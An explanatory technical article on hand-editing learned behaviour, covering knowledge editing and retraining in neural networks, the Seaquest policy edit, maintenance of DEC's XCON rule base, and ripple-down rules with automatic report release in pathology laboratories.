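# Editing Learned Behaviour by Hand: Side Effects, Survival Under Retraining, and Use in Oversight

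## What a hand edit is and what retraining can do to it

A hand edit is a change to an AI system's behaviour that a person specifies and makes directly, instead of relying on training to find it. Engineers made such edits to rule-based expert systems in the 1980s, and researchers now use them to change single facts in language models. Hand edits are appealing because somebody often knows exactly what is wrong, and training a large system again is slow, expensive and liable to introduce new faults. But an edit may also have side effects, which are changes to behaviour that the editor didn't mean to alter. Retraining, which here means anything from a brief adjustment to training a new model, can leave an edit intact or erase it within a few dozen steps.

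In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine should bring divers back to the surface, but the game awards points for killing enemies and none for rescues, so agents that learn from the score leave the divers below. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned one such agent into a short Python program and added a line at the top that sends the submarine up based on a diver's position. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. The edit didn't change the scoring, so further training on the score would again favour play that ignores the divers.

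### Some basics of training

Seaquest agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy maps situations to actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the aim of training as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

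A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far.

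Training a network means lowering a loss, a number that measures its error on the training data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a short step the other way. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, or Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight separately.

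### Where a person can intervene

An editor can work at six places, and they differ in how later training reaches them.

| Place | What the person changes | What later training does to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A condition or conclusion in an expert system | Nothing, unless someone derives the rules again from data |
| Structure of a policy | A branch, threshold or line in a readable learned policy | Nothing directly, but a new fit replaces the whole policy |
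| Weights | Stored numbers in one or more layers | Each step can alter the edited numbers |
| Activations | A direction added or removed while the network runs | Leaves the direction as it is, but changes the layers around it |
| Reward | The score that the agent learns to increase | Carries the change into the policy |
| Prompt | Text that the model reads before it answers | Leaves the text as it is, but may change the model's response to it |

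Unlike the other edits, a new reward does nothing until training resumes. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts human interventions in learning agents by whether they act on the reward, the policy, the exploration or the value function. Shaping the policy directly avoids the need to express the task as a reward, but the person should already know a nearly optimal policy. That requirement is easy to meet when the missing behaviour is "surface with the diver", but hard to meet in most other tasks.

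Weight edits and activation edits are closely related. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a layer as a weight matrix W plus a bias b. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both W and b, while steering, which adds a direction to the activations, changes only b. A fixed steering direction therefore shifts the activations by the same amount for every input at the point where it is added, whereas a change to W can have a large effect on some inputs and almost none on others. This is one reason to expect the two kinds of edit to have different side effects.

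*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights. This ordering makes sense for a system in use, but retraining can reverse it, because any gradient step may change the weights while leaving a prompt stored in a text file unchanged.

### Four measures of an edit

The most explicit tests come from research on knowledge editing, which changes selected facts in a language model, usually through its weights. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) lists the three usual tests. Success, which many papers call "reliability" or "efficacy", is whether the model follows the new knowledge when asked for it directly. Generalisation is whether it also does so under paraphrase and in related contexts. Locality is whether unrelated knowledge stays the same. In the example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong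 Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an editor updates the president of Mexico to Claudia Sheinbaum. "Who is the president of Mexico?" then tests success, and "Who currently leads Mexico?" tests generalisation. A question about the capital of Norway could test locality.

*MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires the edited model F* to return the new answer for in-scope inputs, meaning the edited fact and its rephrasings. For every out-of-scope input x, it requires F*(x) = F(x), where F is the model before the edit. This second condition, locality, concerns whether answers change, not whether they are true, so an unrelated wrong answer counts in the edit's favour if it stays the same. The definitions carry over fairly easily to other systems. In Seaquest, success can be measured by the agent's rescues, and locality by how it plays when no diver is present.

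A good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the others. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes an editing method of that name, reports a success score of 99.70 out of 100 after 3,000 successive edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its locality score was only 44.75, though two rival methods scored below 2. Scores also depend on the test protocol. Many experiments test one edit at a time and restore the original model in between, which hides any damage that builds up over a sequence. Some tests also inflate scores by supplying the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model produces the later ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success fell for all the methods it compared once the models had to continue from their own output, and that it fell most for weak methods.

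Retention, the fourth measure, is the share of successful edits that still work after retraining. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) report the share that fail afterwards, which they call the Edit Flip Ratio. Tracking each edit individually matters because some edits that failed at first work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues observed such cases and call them emergent edits. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 edits work at first, that 720 of those still work after fine-tuning, and that 30 edits that had failed now work. Retention is 720/900, or 80%. Comparing the totals, 750 and 900, would give 83% because it counts the emergent edits.

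### Four kinds of retraining

Fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated data can undo the edit, although in theory this is the mildest case. If a company adapts the model to a new task with examples that have no bearing on the edited behaviour, the new loss neither opposes nor protects the edit, and the weights that carry it may move for other reasons. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, removed all examples related to their edits from the fine-tuning data, and models still lost edited facts more readily than facts from their original training.

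If training instead continues on the objective that produced the fault, the training signal works against the correction. When the agent gets reward only for killing enemies, for example, each detour to the surface takes time that it could have spent scoring. Likewise, resuming training on a language model's old text reinforces the old fact each time the text repeats it. An edit can escape this pressure where the objective favours neither the old behaviour nor the new, for instance in situations that the training data never include. Otherwise, a lasting fix requires correcting the reward or the data too.

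Refitting starts again from the original source and produces a new rule set, tree or program. The Seaquest program came from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Kohler and colleagues ran the game, recorded which action a trained neural network chose in each state, and fitted a decision tree to those choices. They repeated this for ten trees, with 10,000 further game steps each time, and converted the best tree into code. The added line exists only in that code, not in the neural network, so a second distillation would produce a program without it, however well the edited version had worked. Refitting therefore removes the edit completely rather than gradually, and somebody has to put it back or change the source.

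Replacing the model has the same effect on anything stored inside the old one. Li and colleagues criticise current methods for losing their edits at every update of the underlying language model, which forces editors to make them all again. They instead keep the edited facts in a separate small network and connect it to each new model by training only a thin linking module. Prompts and external rules are easier to move because a person can copy them across. But they may not have the intended effect on each new model, which may respond differently to the same words or may no longer have the fault that the rule was meant to correct.

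### A simple model of decay

When training continues from edited weights, a short calculation shows what decides the speed of the loss. Let w be the vector of all the weights, and suppose that the training loss is quadratic with its minimum at w*:

L(w) = ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss and so describes its curvature, that is, how sharply it bends in each direction. The gradient is H(w − w*), and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

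wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηH(wₜ − w*)

Now run the training twice, once from the unedited weights w₀ and once from w₀ + δ₀, where δ₀ is the hand edit. Subtracting one run from the other cancels w*, and the difference δ between them obeys

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) δₜ, and therefore δₜ = (I − ηH)ᵗ δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal Distill, derives the same factor for the distance to the minimum. With η = 0.1, the arithmetic is as follows.

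| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Left after 50 steps | Left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5% | practically nothing |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 95% | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.01 | 1.001 | 105% | 165% |

The same edit, under the same training, can thus vanish or last almost indefinitely, depending on the direction in which it moved the weights. In the table, δ measures the gap between the edited and unedited runs, so it can shrink because either run changes. If the retraining data contain the fault, the edited run returns to it. If they instead contain the correction, the unedited run learns it and δ shrinks just as fast, but both runs then have the edited behaviour.

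Curvature also links an edit's side effects to how long it survives retraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that when a trained model's weights move, its loss on the old data rises by about half the squared distance times the curvature in that direction. By this estimate, a hand edit of length 1 raises the loss by 0.5 where the curvature is 1, but by only 0.005 where it is 0.01. If training then continues on the old data, the edits that raised this loss most disappear fastest.

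Trained networks usually have many flat directions, along which small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss, so retraining might leave edits along them intact. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes the usual pattern as a large bulk of curvatures near zero with a few isolated large ones. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how a slight change to the starting weights of a small digit-recognition network, with 4,810 parameters, would carry through to the end of training. The change came through almost unchanged along about 3,000 directions, shrank along about 750 and grew along about 500. But the 3,000 directions had virtually no effect on the network's answers for ordinary digits and mattered only for very unusual inputs, such as white noise. The experiment perturbed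 an untrained network, so it is only indirect evidence about edits to a finished one. Still, it suggests that an edit which changes behaviour on familiar inputs has to use directions that training also uses, and that the safest edits concern inputs absent from the training data.

The derivation assumes that both runs minimise the same loss by plain gradient descent, on the same data in the same order, with a constant learning rate and constant curvature. It also assumes that training updates the weights that hold the edit; the part of δ in any frozen weights does not change. Real training breaks most of these conditions. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the rates. If tuned to the direction with curvature 0.01, it would leave about 52% of the edit in that direction after 50 steps instead of 95%. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central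 Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows that curvature tends to rise during training until its largest value reaches about 2/η, which is 20 in the example above. Beyond that threshold the factor 1 − ηλ drops below −1, and in a quadratic model the oscillations would grow without limit. In real networks the oscillations bring the curvature back down, which cannot happen in a quadratic model because its curvature is fixed. Negative curvature, which makes differences grow, is not rare either. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found very large negative values in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, although its estimate rests on a single text collection and ten iterations of the numerical method.

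Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested whether a small change in a language model's weights has a proportional effect later in training, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They changed the weights slightly, replayed the same batches, and tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest competitor. A linear model's predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 or better under SGD, but under Adam the effect stopped being proportional after about ten steps. Even under SGD, five predictions of forgetting failed, because a model forgets a fact only when its margin falls below zero, and in the smallest model that took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the linear model.

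## Maintaining the rules of XCON, a computer-configuration system

From January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, used a program called R1 to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into assembly plans. Inside the company R1 was known as XCON, a name Polit (1984) also uses in *R1 and Beyond*. R1 was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. People wrote all of its rules, and it learned none from data. Its history therefore shows the drawbacks of hand editing when no retraining can undo the edits.

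DEC let customers choose from a large number of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order listed about 90 components. Somebody had to check that nothing was missing, then work out which board went into which slot and which cable joined what. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) put the number of supported components at about 420, each with about eight relevant properties, not counting the rules for combining them.

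### How the rules fire

R1's rules are if-then statements written in the language OPS4 and later in its successor, OPS5. They all read and write a shared working memory, which holds the components on the order, the partly built configuration, the results of calculations and the name of the current subtask. The interpreter, the program that runs the rules, repeats a cycle. It finds every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies, picks one (a step called conflict resolution) and carries out its actions, which usually add, change or delete items in the working memory. The changed working memory then satisfies a different set of rules in the next cycle. An average order took about a thousand cycles.

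Several rules match on almost every cycle. Often it makes no difference which goes first, but R1 relies heavily on a preference for special cases. If one match uses all the items another uses and at least one more, the interpreter picks the match with more items. Each rule also applies only within a named subtask, which narrows the choice further because a subtask has about eight rules on average.

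The three rules below, simplified from McDermott's descriptions, all belong to the subtask of assigning power supplies.

| Rule | Further conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | None | End the subtask |
| Ordinary | A module of any type is in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and a supply is available | Put the supply in the space |
| Special | The module is a unibus adaptor (which links the computer to peripheral devices), there is space for its power supply, a supply is available, and so is an H7101 regulator | Put the supply and the regulator in the space |

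Suppose R1 starts with only the first two rules and has just placed a unibus adaptor. Both rules match, but the ordinary rule uses more items, so it fires and installs the supply. That supply is then no longer available, so the ordinary rule stops matching and the leave rule ends the subtask.

An expert now points out that a unibus adaptor needs a regulator, and a maintainer adds the special rule. On the next order with this adaptor, all three rules match. The special rule uses everything the ordinary rule uses, plus the regulator, so it fires first and takes the supply. The ordinary rule never fires again for this adaptor. Nobody edited the ordinary rule, neither rule refers to the other, and the interpreter gives no warning.

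So far this is what the maintainer wanted. But if someone later changes the ordinary rule to put supplies in a different position, the change will have no effect on unibus adaptors, because the special rule still contains the old instruction. The special rule can also fail to override the ordinary one when it should. If no regulator is available, the special rule doesn't match, and the ordinary rule installs the supply without one. R1 had a further rule for that situation, which added the missing regulator to the order.

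### Growth by exception

Most early edits to R1 followed this pattern, which McDermott calls rule splitting. He showed the program's output to experienced configurers and, when they found a mistake, asked what they would have done instead and how they would have known to do it. Sometimes the answer depended on something R1 already recorded, so he could copy the faulty rule and add a condition. More often R1 lacked the relevant information and needed extra rules to collect it. The faulty rule was easy to find because the subtask in which the mistake occurred was usually obvious. He reports that side effects were rare and usually stayed within that subtask.

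That evidence about locality is encouraging, but it comes from the man who wrote the rules, when there were fewer than 800 of them. Getting the exceptions out of the experts was the more immediate difficulty. They could describe the ordinary procedure well and assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant, but when they saw R1's output, they asked how it could have done that. The rule base tripled between April and September 1979, and the added rules dealt mostly with special situations.

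DEC tested the result that autumn on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on each later one. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that the developers corrected the faults after each batch of ten and reran the failed orders with the next batch. Rerunning a failed order shows whether the edit worked, but checking for side effects also requires rerunning orders that were right before.

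Wider use revealed many more faults. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders that R1 processed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly one order in six. Many people at DEC had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test. McDermott concluded that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

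Some requests for change were unrelated to mistakes. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, one of the main reasons it was built. But factories receiving such an order assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so a plan containing the extra parts was no use to them. The developers added about 50 rules that configured these orders a second time without the incomplete items. To handle special requests from customers, they added about 100 more rules that ran at particular points, changed the working memory and let the ordinary rules continue. Both extensions left the existing rules almost unchanged.

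XCON grew steadily in later years. The table's counts up to 1980 are McDermott's. Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history, summarises a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last figure in the table.

| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | First demonstration |
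| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1982 | About 2,000 | Extended to further models |
| November 1983 | About 3,300 | Covers every DEC system sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day, so the work needed a permanent staff. In 1980 DEC planned a group of 12, including five people to maintain and develop the rules and three to collect component data. New maintainers took about three months to become proficient enough in OPS5 to make suitable changes. According to Kube-Dojo, staff who had once configured orders themselves became reviewers and mentors for the program. Wrong or missing rules eventually became rare, but missing component descriptions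 and product changes still caused problems after tens of thousands of orders. Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change.

The 1980 rewrite, which cut the program to 500 rules, is the closest thing in this history to retraining. Four people spent about four person-months on it. A direct translation into OPS5 would have taken a few weeks, but they also wanted to clean up after a year of additions, which had left problems such as several rules doing the work of one. They removed about 150 rules by cutting redundancy, generalising and simplifying. About 150 more became unnecessary for other reasons, while some 50 new rules took over old functions or added capabilities. Unlike a refit from data, the rewrite let people decide which earlier corrections to keep. McDermott thought that incremental growth was unavoidable in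 such a task and would always tend to produce a convoluted rule base, and that R1 would probably need rewriting again.

### What the maintainers could read

Because XCON's rules were readable, a maintainer could trace a bad configuration to a particular rule, discuss it with an engineer who knew the hardware, and change that rule without touching the rest. None of this is possible with an individual weight in a neural network. But a rule's text gives only the conditions under which it may fire. Whether it does fire also depends on which other rules match at that moment and on what earlier rules have put into working memory.

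Across McDermott's 20 sample orders, leaving out rules that only produced the printed output, a rule had about two different immediate successors on average, and one rule had twelve. About a third of the rules fired on every order, and another third fired on none. A regression test that checked whether those 20 orders still came out right after an edit would therefore have revealed nothing about faults inside the third that never fired. McDermott suspected that 200 orders would leave very few rules unused, but many of the exceptions would still have fired only occasionally.

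People also couldn't find missing knowledge by reading the rules. In the first version, McDermott wrote two of the subtasks as ordinary program routines instead of rules because the experts insisted that they had supplied all the knowledge needed. The experts were wrong, and the 1980 rewrite replaced the routines with about 25 rules.

### Measuring how rules affect each other

Other teams had the same problem. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe an OPS5 program that turned astronomers' observing proposals into detailed parameters for scheduling. Eight months after it went into operation, its main author handed it to a colleague who barely knew the project. The rules were grouped into files by function, which gave the new maintainer good examples to copy but no way to tell what a new rule might disturb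 further on.

Some developers had proposed grouping rules automatically by "relatedness", a weighted count of the facts that two rules share. Lindenmayer and colleagues objected that the weights were rather arbitrary, that rules could still interact subtly within a group or between groups, and that nothing kept the number of groups small. They proposed a network of links instead. One rule feeds another if some action of the first produces a fact that could match some condition of the second. Two patterns match if they belong to the same class of facts and no attribute has conflicting fixed values. The coupling of the whole rule base is then

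coupling = actual links / n²

where n is the number of rules and n² is the largest possible number of links. At a value of 1, any rule could interfere with any other.

The network also gives a list of rules to check after an edit. If a new rule creates a fact, the list contains the rules it feeds. If the new rule deletes a fact, the list contains the other rules that test for that kind of fact. Suppose rule A feeds B and C, rule D feeds C, E and F, and a new rule deletes the facts that A and D create. The maintainer should check B, C, E and F, but not A or D. The method would also catch the problem in the power-supply example, because the special rule uses up a supply that the ordinary rule needs.

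This is more useful as a checklist than as a score. Suppose every rule feeds ten others. The coupling is then 10/n, which is 0.04 for 250 rules and 0.0016 for 6,200. The larger rule base looks 25 times less coupled, although each rule still feeds ten others and there are 62,000 links to understand instead of 2,500. The checklist covers only direct effects, and it includes every rule that might be affected under some data, not only those that will be. In 1987 Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool, so they had no measurements of how long the lists would be in practice.

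### Making control explicit

DEC responded by writing a new rule language, RIME, and beginning to rebuild the system in it as XCON-in-RIME. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare" in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, and trace much of the difficulty to rules whose functions and roles nobody had clearly specified. In the power-supply example, the special rule exists to override the ordinary one, but that purpose appears nowhere in its text. The override happens because the interpreter generally prefers matches with more items. Making control explicit means writing such decisions down where a maintainer can see them.

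Soloway and colleagues assessed whether RIME would make maintenance easier, but DEC was still writing XCON-in-RIME at the time. They therefore had no evidence from years of upkeep, the period over which the original XCON had become hard to change.

Yen and colleagues built their own language, CLASP, which provides a detailed example of explicit control. A CLASP rule contains only the name of an operation to perform. The methods for performing it are listed separately under that name, and each operation has its own procedure for choosing among them. By default, the system first drops any method that the programmer has explicitly ranked below another candidate, then any that has a more specific alternative, and finally picks the most recently defined of those left. An operation that displays warnings about a car can instead run every applicable method, so that a warning about a low tyre doesn't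 prevent one about low brake fluid.

CLASP also defines "more specific" precisely: method B is more specific than method A if both belong to the same operation and A is applicable in every situation where B is. CLASP can determine this from the methods' conditions, whereas OPS4 compares the items that two rules match during a run. A maintainer could therefore learn that a new method will displace an old one before running any orders. The comparison can take a lot of computation because the number of ways to pair up the variables of two methods grows exponentially, so CLASP uses several shortcuts to limit the search. Yen and colleagues illustrate the benefits for maintenance with an example far simpler than XCON, whose 6,200 rules change by half every year.

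Explicit control makes an override easier to see, but the maintainer still has to decide how widely it should apply. Ripple-down rules narrow that decision by attaching each exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer.

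## Pathologists correcting a laboratory expert system one case at a time

Ripple-down rules grew out of a maintenance problem similar to XCON's but smaller. From 1984 the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney used an expert system, Garvan ES-1, to add diagnostic comments to thyroid test results. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became hard to maintain. Paul Compton, one of its developers, worked with a colleague on a structure in which each correction applies only where the mistake occurred. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that rebuilding Garvan ES-1 in this form took about 550 simpler rules, and that the pace of adding rules rose from two a day to ten an hour. Some of that gain may have come from people already knowing the answers the new system had to give.

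The experts who helped build XCON were bad at listing exceptions but quick to spot a wrong configuration. Ripple-down rules rely on the same ability. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes experts at the Garvan Institute who looked at a case, made a recommendation and, if asked, pointed to a few features that justified it, which is all the method requires of them.

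### Two corrections to a thyroid rule base

The rules form a tree. Each rule has conditions, a diagnosis and up to two branches, one for cases that meet the conditions and one for cases that don't. The program follows a single path for each case and gives the diagnosis from the last rule on that path whose conditions the case meets.

The table shows part of the rebuilt thyroid system, with two corrections that Gaines and Compton use as an example. Each rule's name combines the number of the case that prompted it with the code number of its diagnosis, so rule 25.11 came from case 25 and gives diagnosis 11. T3 and FTI are measures of thyroid hormone, and TSH is the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

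| Rule | When the program tests it | Conditions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Always | None | 00 (no thyroid disorder) |
| 2.32 | If an earlier rule for high T3 fails | T3 low, FTI low | 32 |
| 25.11 | Only if 2.32 holds | TSH high | 11 |
| 41.15 (first correction) | Only if 25.11 holds | Sick | 15 |
| 79.14 (second correction) | Only if 2.32 holds and 25.11 fails | TSH missing, hypothyroid, sick | 14 |

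Case 41 had low T3, low FTI and high TSH. It met the conditions of rules 2.32 and 25.11, so the program gave diagnosis 11, but the right answer was 15. The new rule therefore had to go beneath 25.11, on the branch for cases that meet 25.11's conditions. To help the expert choose the new rule's conditions, the program displayed case 41 next to case 25, the "cornerstone case" it had stored when somebody wrote rule 25.11. From several differences between the two records, the expert chose the fact that patient 41 was sick and patient 25 was not, so case 25 still gets diagnosis 11.

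Case 79 also had low T3 and FTI, but no TSH result. Rule 2.32 held and rule 25.11 failed, so the program gave diagnosis 32 instead of 14. This time the mistake came from rule 2.32, so the expert had to separate case 79 from that rule's cornerstone, case 2. Sickness alone would not have separated them, because patient 2 was sick too. The expert chose the missing TSH result, the entry for hypothyroidism, and sickness as conditions. The program never tests the new rule when TSH is high, so the rule cannot affect the first correction.

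The expert could have edited rule 25.11, for instance by adding "not sick" to its conditions. But every sick patient with high TSH would then have reverted to diagnosis 32 unless another rule applied, and the expert would have had to consider the cases under rule 2.32 as well. Adding an exception avoids this, because the new rule can change the diagnosis only for cases that one particular rule would otherwise have diagnosed. In XCON, by contrast, a new rule could displace any other rule that matched at the same time.

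Within that group, though, the check protects only stored cases. Suppose an earlier patient had the same three test results as patient 41, was also sick, and correctly received diagnosis 11. The program would now give 15, and a comparison with case 25 would not reveal the change. Preston, Compton and colleagues acknowledge in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the validation is incomplete. Gaines had suggested storing every case and checking each new rule against all of them.

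### Reports that need several comments

Each path gives only one conclusion, but laboratory reports often need several comments. A later version of the method therefore tests every top-level rule and the exceptions to each one that holds, so that every path can contribute a comment. But a new top-level rule might now apply to any stored case. When the expert writes some conditions, the program shows a cornerstone that also meets them, and the expert adds a condition to exclude it. This repeats until no unwanted cornerstone meets the conditions. Preston and colleagues report that the rule is usually precise enough after two or three cases. To remove a comment without replacing it, the expert adds a "stopping rule", an exception that produces no comment.

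The commercial software also lets experts accept a new rule's effect on stored cases. The vendor's *RippleDown User Guide* (Pacific Knowledge Systems, 2019) tells them to review every cornerstone that the rule would affect and either add a condition to exclude it or accept the change. Without the second option, the stored cases would also preserve old mistakes and outdated advice.

Keeping corrections local means that experts may have to enter the same knowledge several times. Richards gives the example of a program that identifies animals and has two rules for frogs, one for croaking and one for eating flies. Both rules misclassify a toad that croaks and eats flies, so the expert has to write two exceptions. Commercial versions can copy the first exception to the other places automatically. Definitions can multiply in the same way. Preston and colleagues describe a system in which "high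 TSH" means a value above 6, which is misleading for a patient with 6.5 and other borderline results. The expert leaves the definition alone and writes an exception that uses a threshold of 8. This is safe for every other rule that mentions high TSH, but if five of them have the same problem, they need five exceptions. If the laboratory later changes its thresholds, someone has to find them all.

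### PEIRS and Labwizard

The first large test was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used from 1991 to 1995. In nine months of operation it acquired over 950 rules for thyroid function, arterial blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance during routine work and, unlike XCON's maintainers, needed no programming skills. But PEIRS used the single-conclusion tree, so the pathologist had to enter rules more than once when reports needed several comments.

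PEIRS eventually had about 2,000 rules, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method. The laboratory issued some 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them, which a pathologist checked. The hospital then installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS or receive its comments, so PEIRS went out of use. Retraining had not changed the rules, and nobody had found them to be wrong.

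Members of the PEIRS group later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sold the method to laboratories as Labwizard and then as RippleDown. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) analysed 29 months of its activity logs, during which experts added over 16,000 rules and the software processed over 6 million cases. Richards reports an average of about one minute of an expert's time per rule, which would total about 270 hours.

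When rules are easy to add, they can accumulate until nobody is likely to read them all. The largest knowledge base in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* has about 16,000 rules, which experts added over years. Its size may depend on the experts as well as the subject. One expert may want far more specific comments than another, or may repeat the same exception in more places, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of rules alone.

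Later logs show the same pace over longer periods. Another knowledge base in the same appendix reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each year after that. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) found that experts could add rules very quickly regardless of the knowledge base's size or age.

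These results come from people with a financial interest in the vendor, including Compton, who holds shares in it. In the logs, "accurate" means only that a pathologist approved the report, or at least did not change it. Nobody compared the comments with what later happened to the patients. The times and rule counts are more reliable because the software recorded them directly.

### Refitting the rules from data

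Gaines and Compton also wrote an algorithm, Induct, that builds a ripple-down tree from labelled cases without an expert. From 8,000 thyroid cases it produced 195 rules, which misdiagnosed 2.31% of 1,514 other cases. The 550 handwritten rules had an error rate of 2.8%. When Induct used all 9,514 cases, its rules contained 478 conditions, compared with 731 in the manual set. It is not surprising that Induct's rules were more compact, because an expert writes each rule from a single mistake, whereas the algorithm uses statistics on every relevant case.

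Like any refit, this one discards the hand edits. The new tree reproduces a correction's effect only if the data contain enough cases with the corrected diagnosis, described by the attributes the expert used. The second requirement is harder to meet, because experts often introduce new attributes as they write rules, and an algorithm working from a fixed list cannot add them. Gaines and Compton suggest building the system by hand while data are scarce and using induction later to reduce the number of rules.

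A rule base can also become less accurate if nobody edits it. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight consecutive periods and used Induct to build rules from each. The rules from the first period were wrong on 0.5% of the cases they came from, 4.3% of those in the next period and 14.1% of those in the fifth. Gaines and Compton link the sharpest change, in 1984, to new hospital procedures. Hand-written rules would have faced the same changes, which is one reason laboratories might keep adding rules for years.

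### Releasing reports without a check

RippleDown can release a type of report without manual review once a pathologist trusts it. The program always sends a report with a new combination of comments to a person first. The pathologist then sets a release percentage for each type of report. At 90%, the program picks one report in ten at random for a manual check.

Such a sample reveals rare faults slowly. If a comment is wrong for one patient in 100 and its release setting is 90%, a reviewer will see a wrong report about once in every 1,000 reports. By then, about nine other wrong reports will have gone out unchecked.

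Automatic release also makes low edit rates hard to interpret, because staff can't edit reports they don't see. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013), a white paper for the vendor, reports on 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories. Of 7.5 million reports, 85.4% went out unchecked. Staff changed 9.7% of the reports they checked, or about 1.5% of all reports. The 9.7% isn't an error rate either, because pathologists hold back the reports they trust least, so the checked reports aren't a representative sample. Many of the edits also only adjusted wording or removed notes meant for laboratory staff.

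Compton considers the rate of rule-writing a better measure of genuine errors. Only 3.5% of the edited reports, or about 0.3% of all reports checked, led to a new rule. But this measure also depends on how carefully reviewers check the reports. In one knowledge base, edits fell to zero without any new rules. Compton infers that staff had decided their small changes were not worth making, but the logs would look the same if they had started checking less carefully.

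Checking every new combination of comments does not solve the problem, because a familiar comment can appear on an unfamiliar patient's report. Pacific Knowledge Systems acknowledges this in its guide and tells experts to regularly review a representative sample of every type of output.

### Warnings for unusual cases

Random sampling ignores how unusual a case is. Compton's group tried to flag unusual cases with a technique they called prudence. For each path through the tree, the program records the values seen so far for each attribute, or their range if the attribute is numeric. It issues a warning when a new case has a value outside that record. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program adds the new value to the record. If the expert writes a new rule instead, the program starts a record for that rule from the single case.

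In the first study, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The program flagged every error, but it also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. An expert could therefore have left more than half of the reports unchecked without missing an error.

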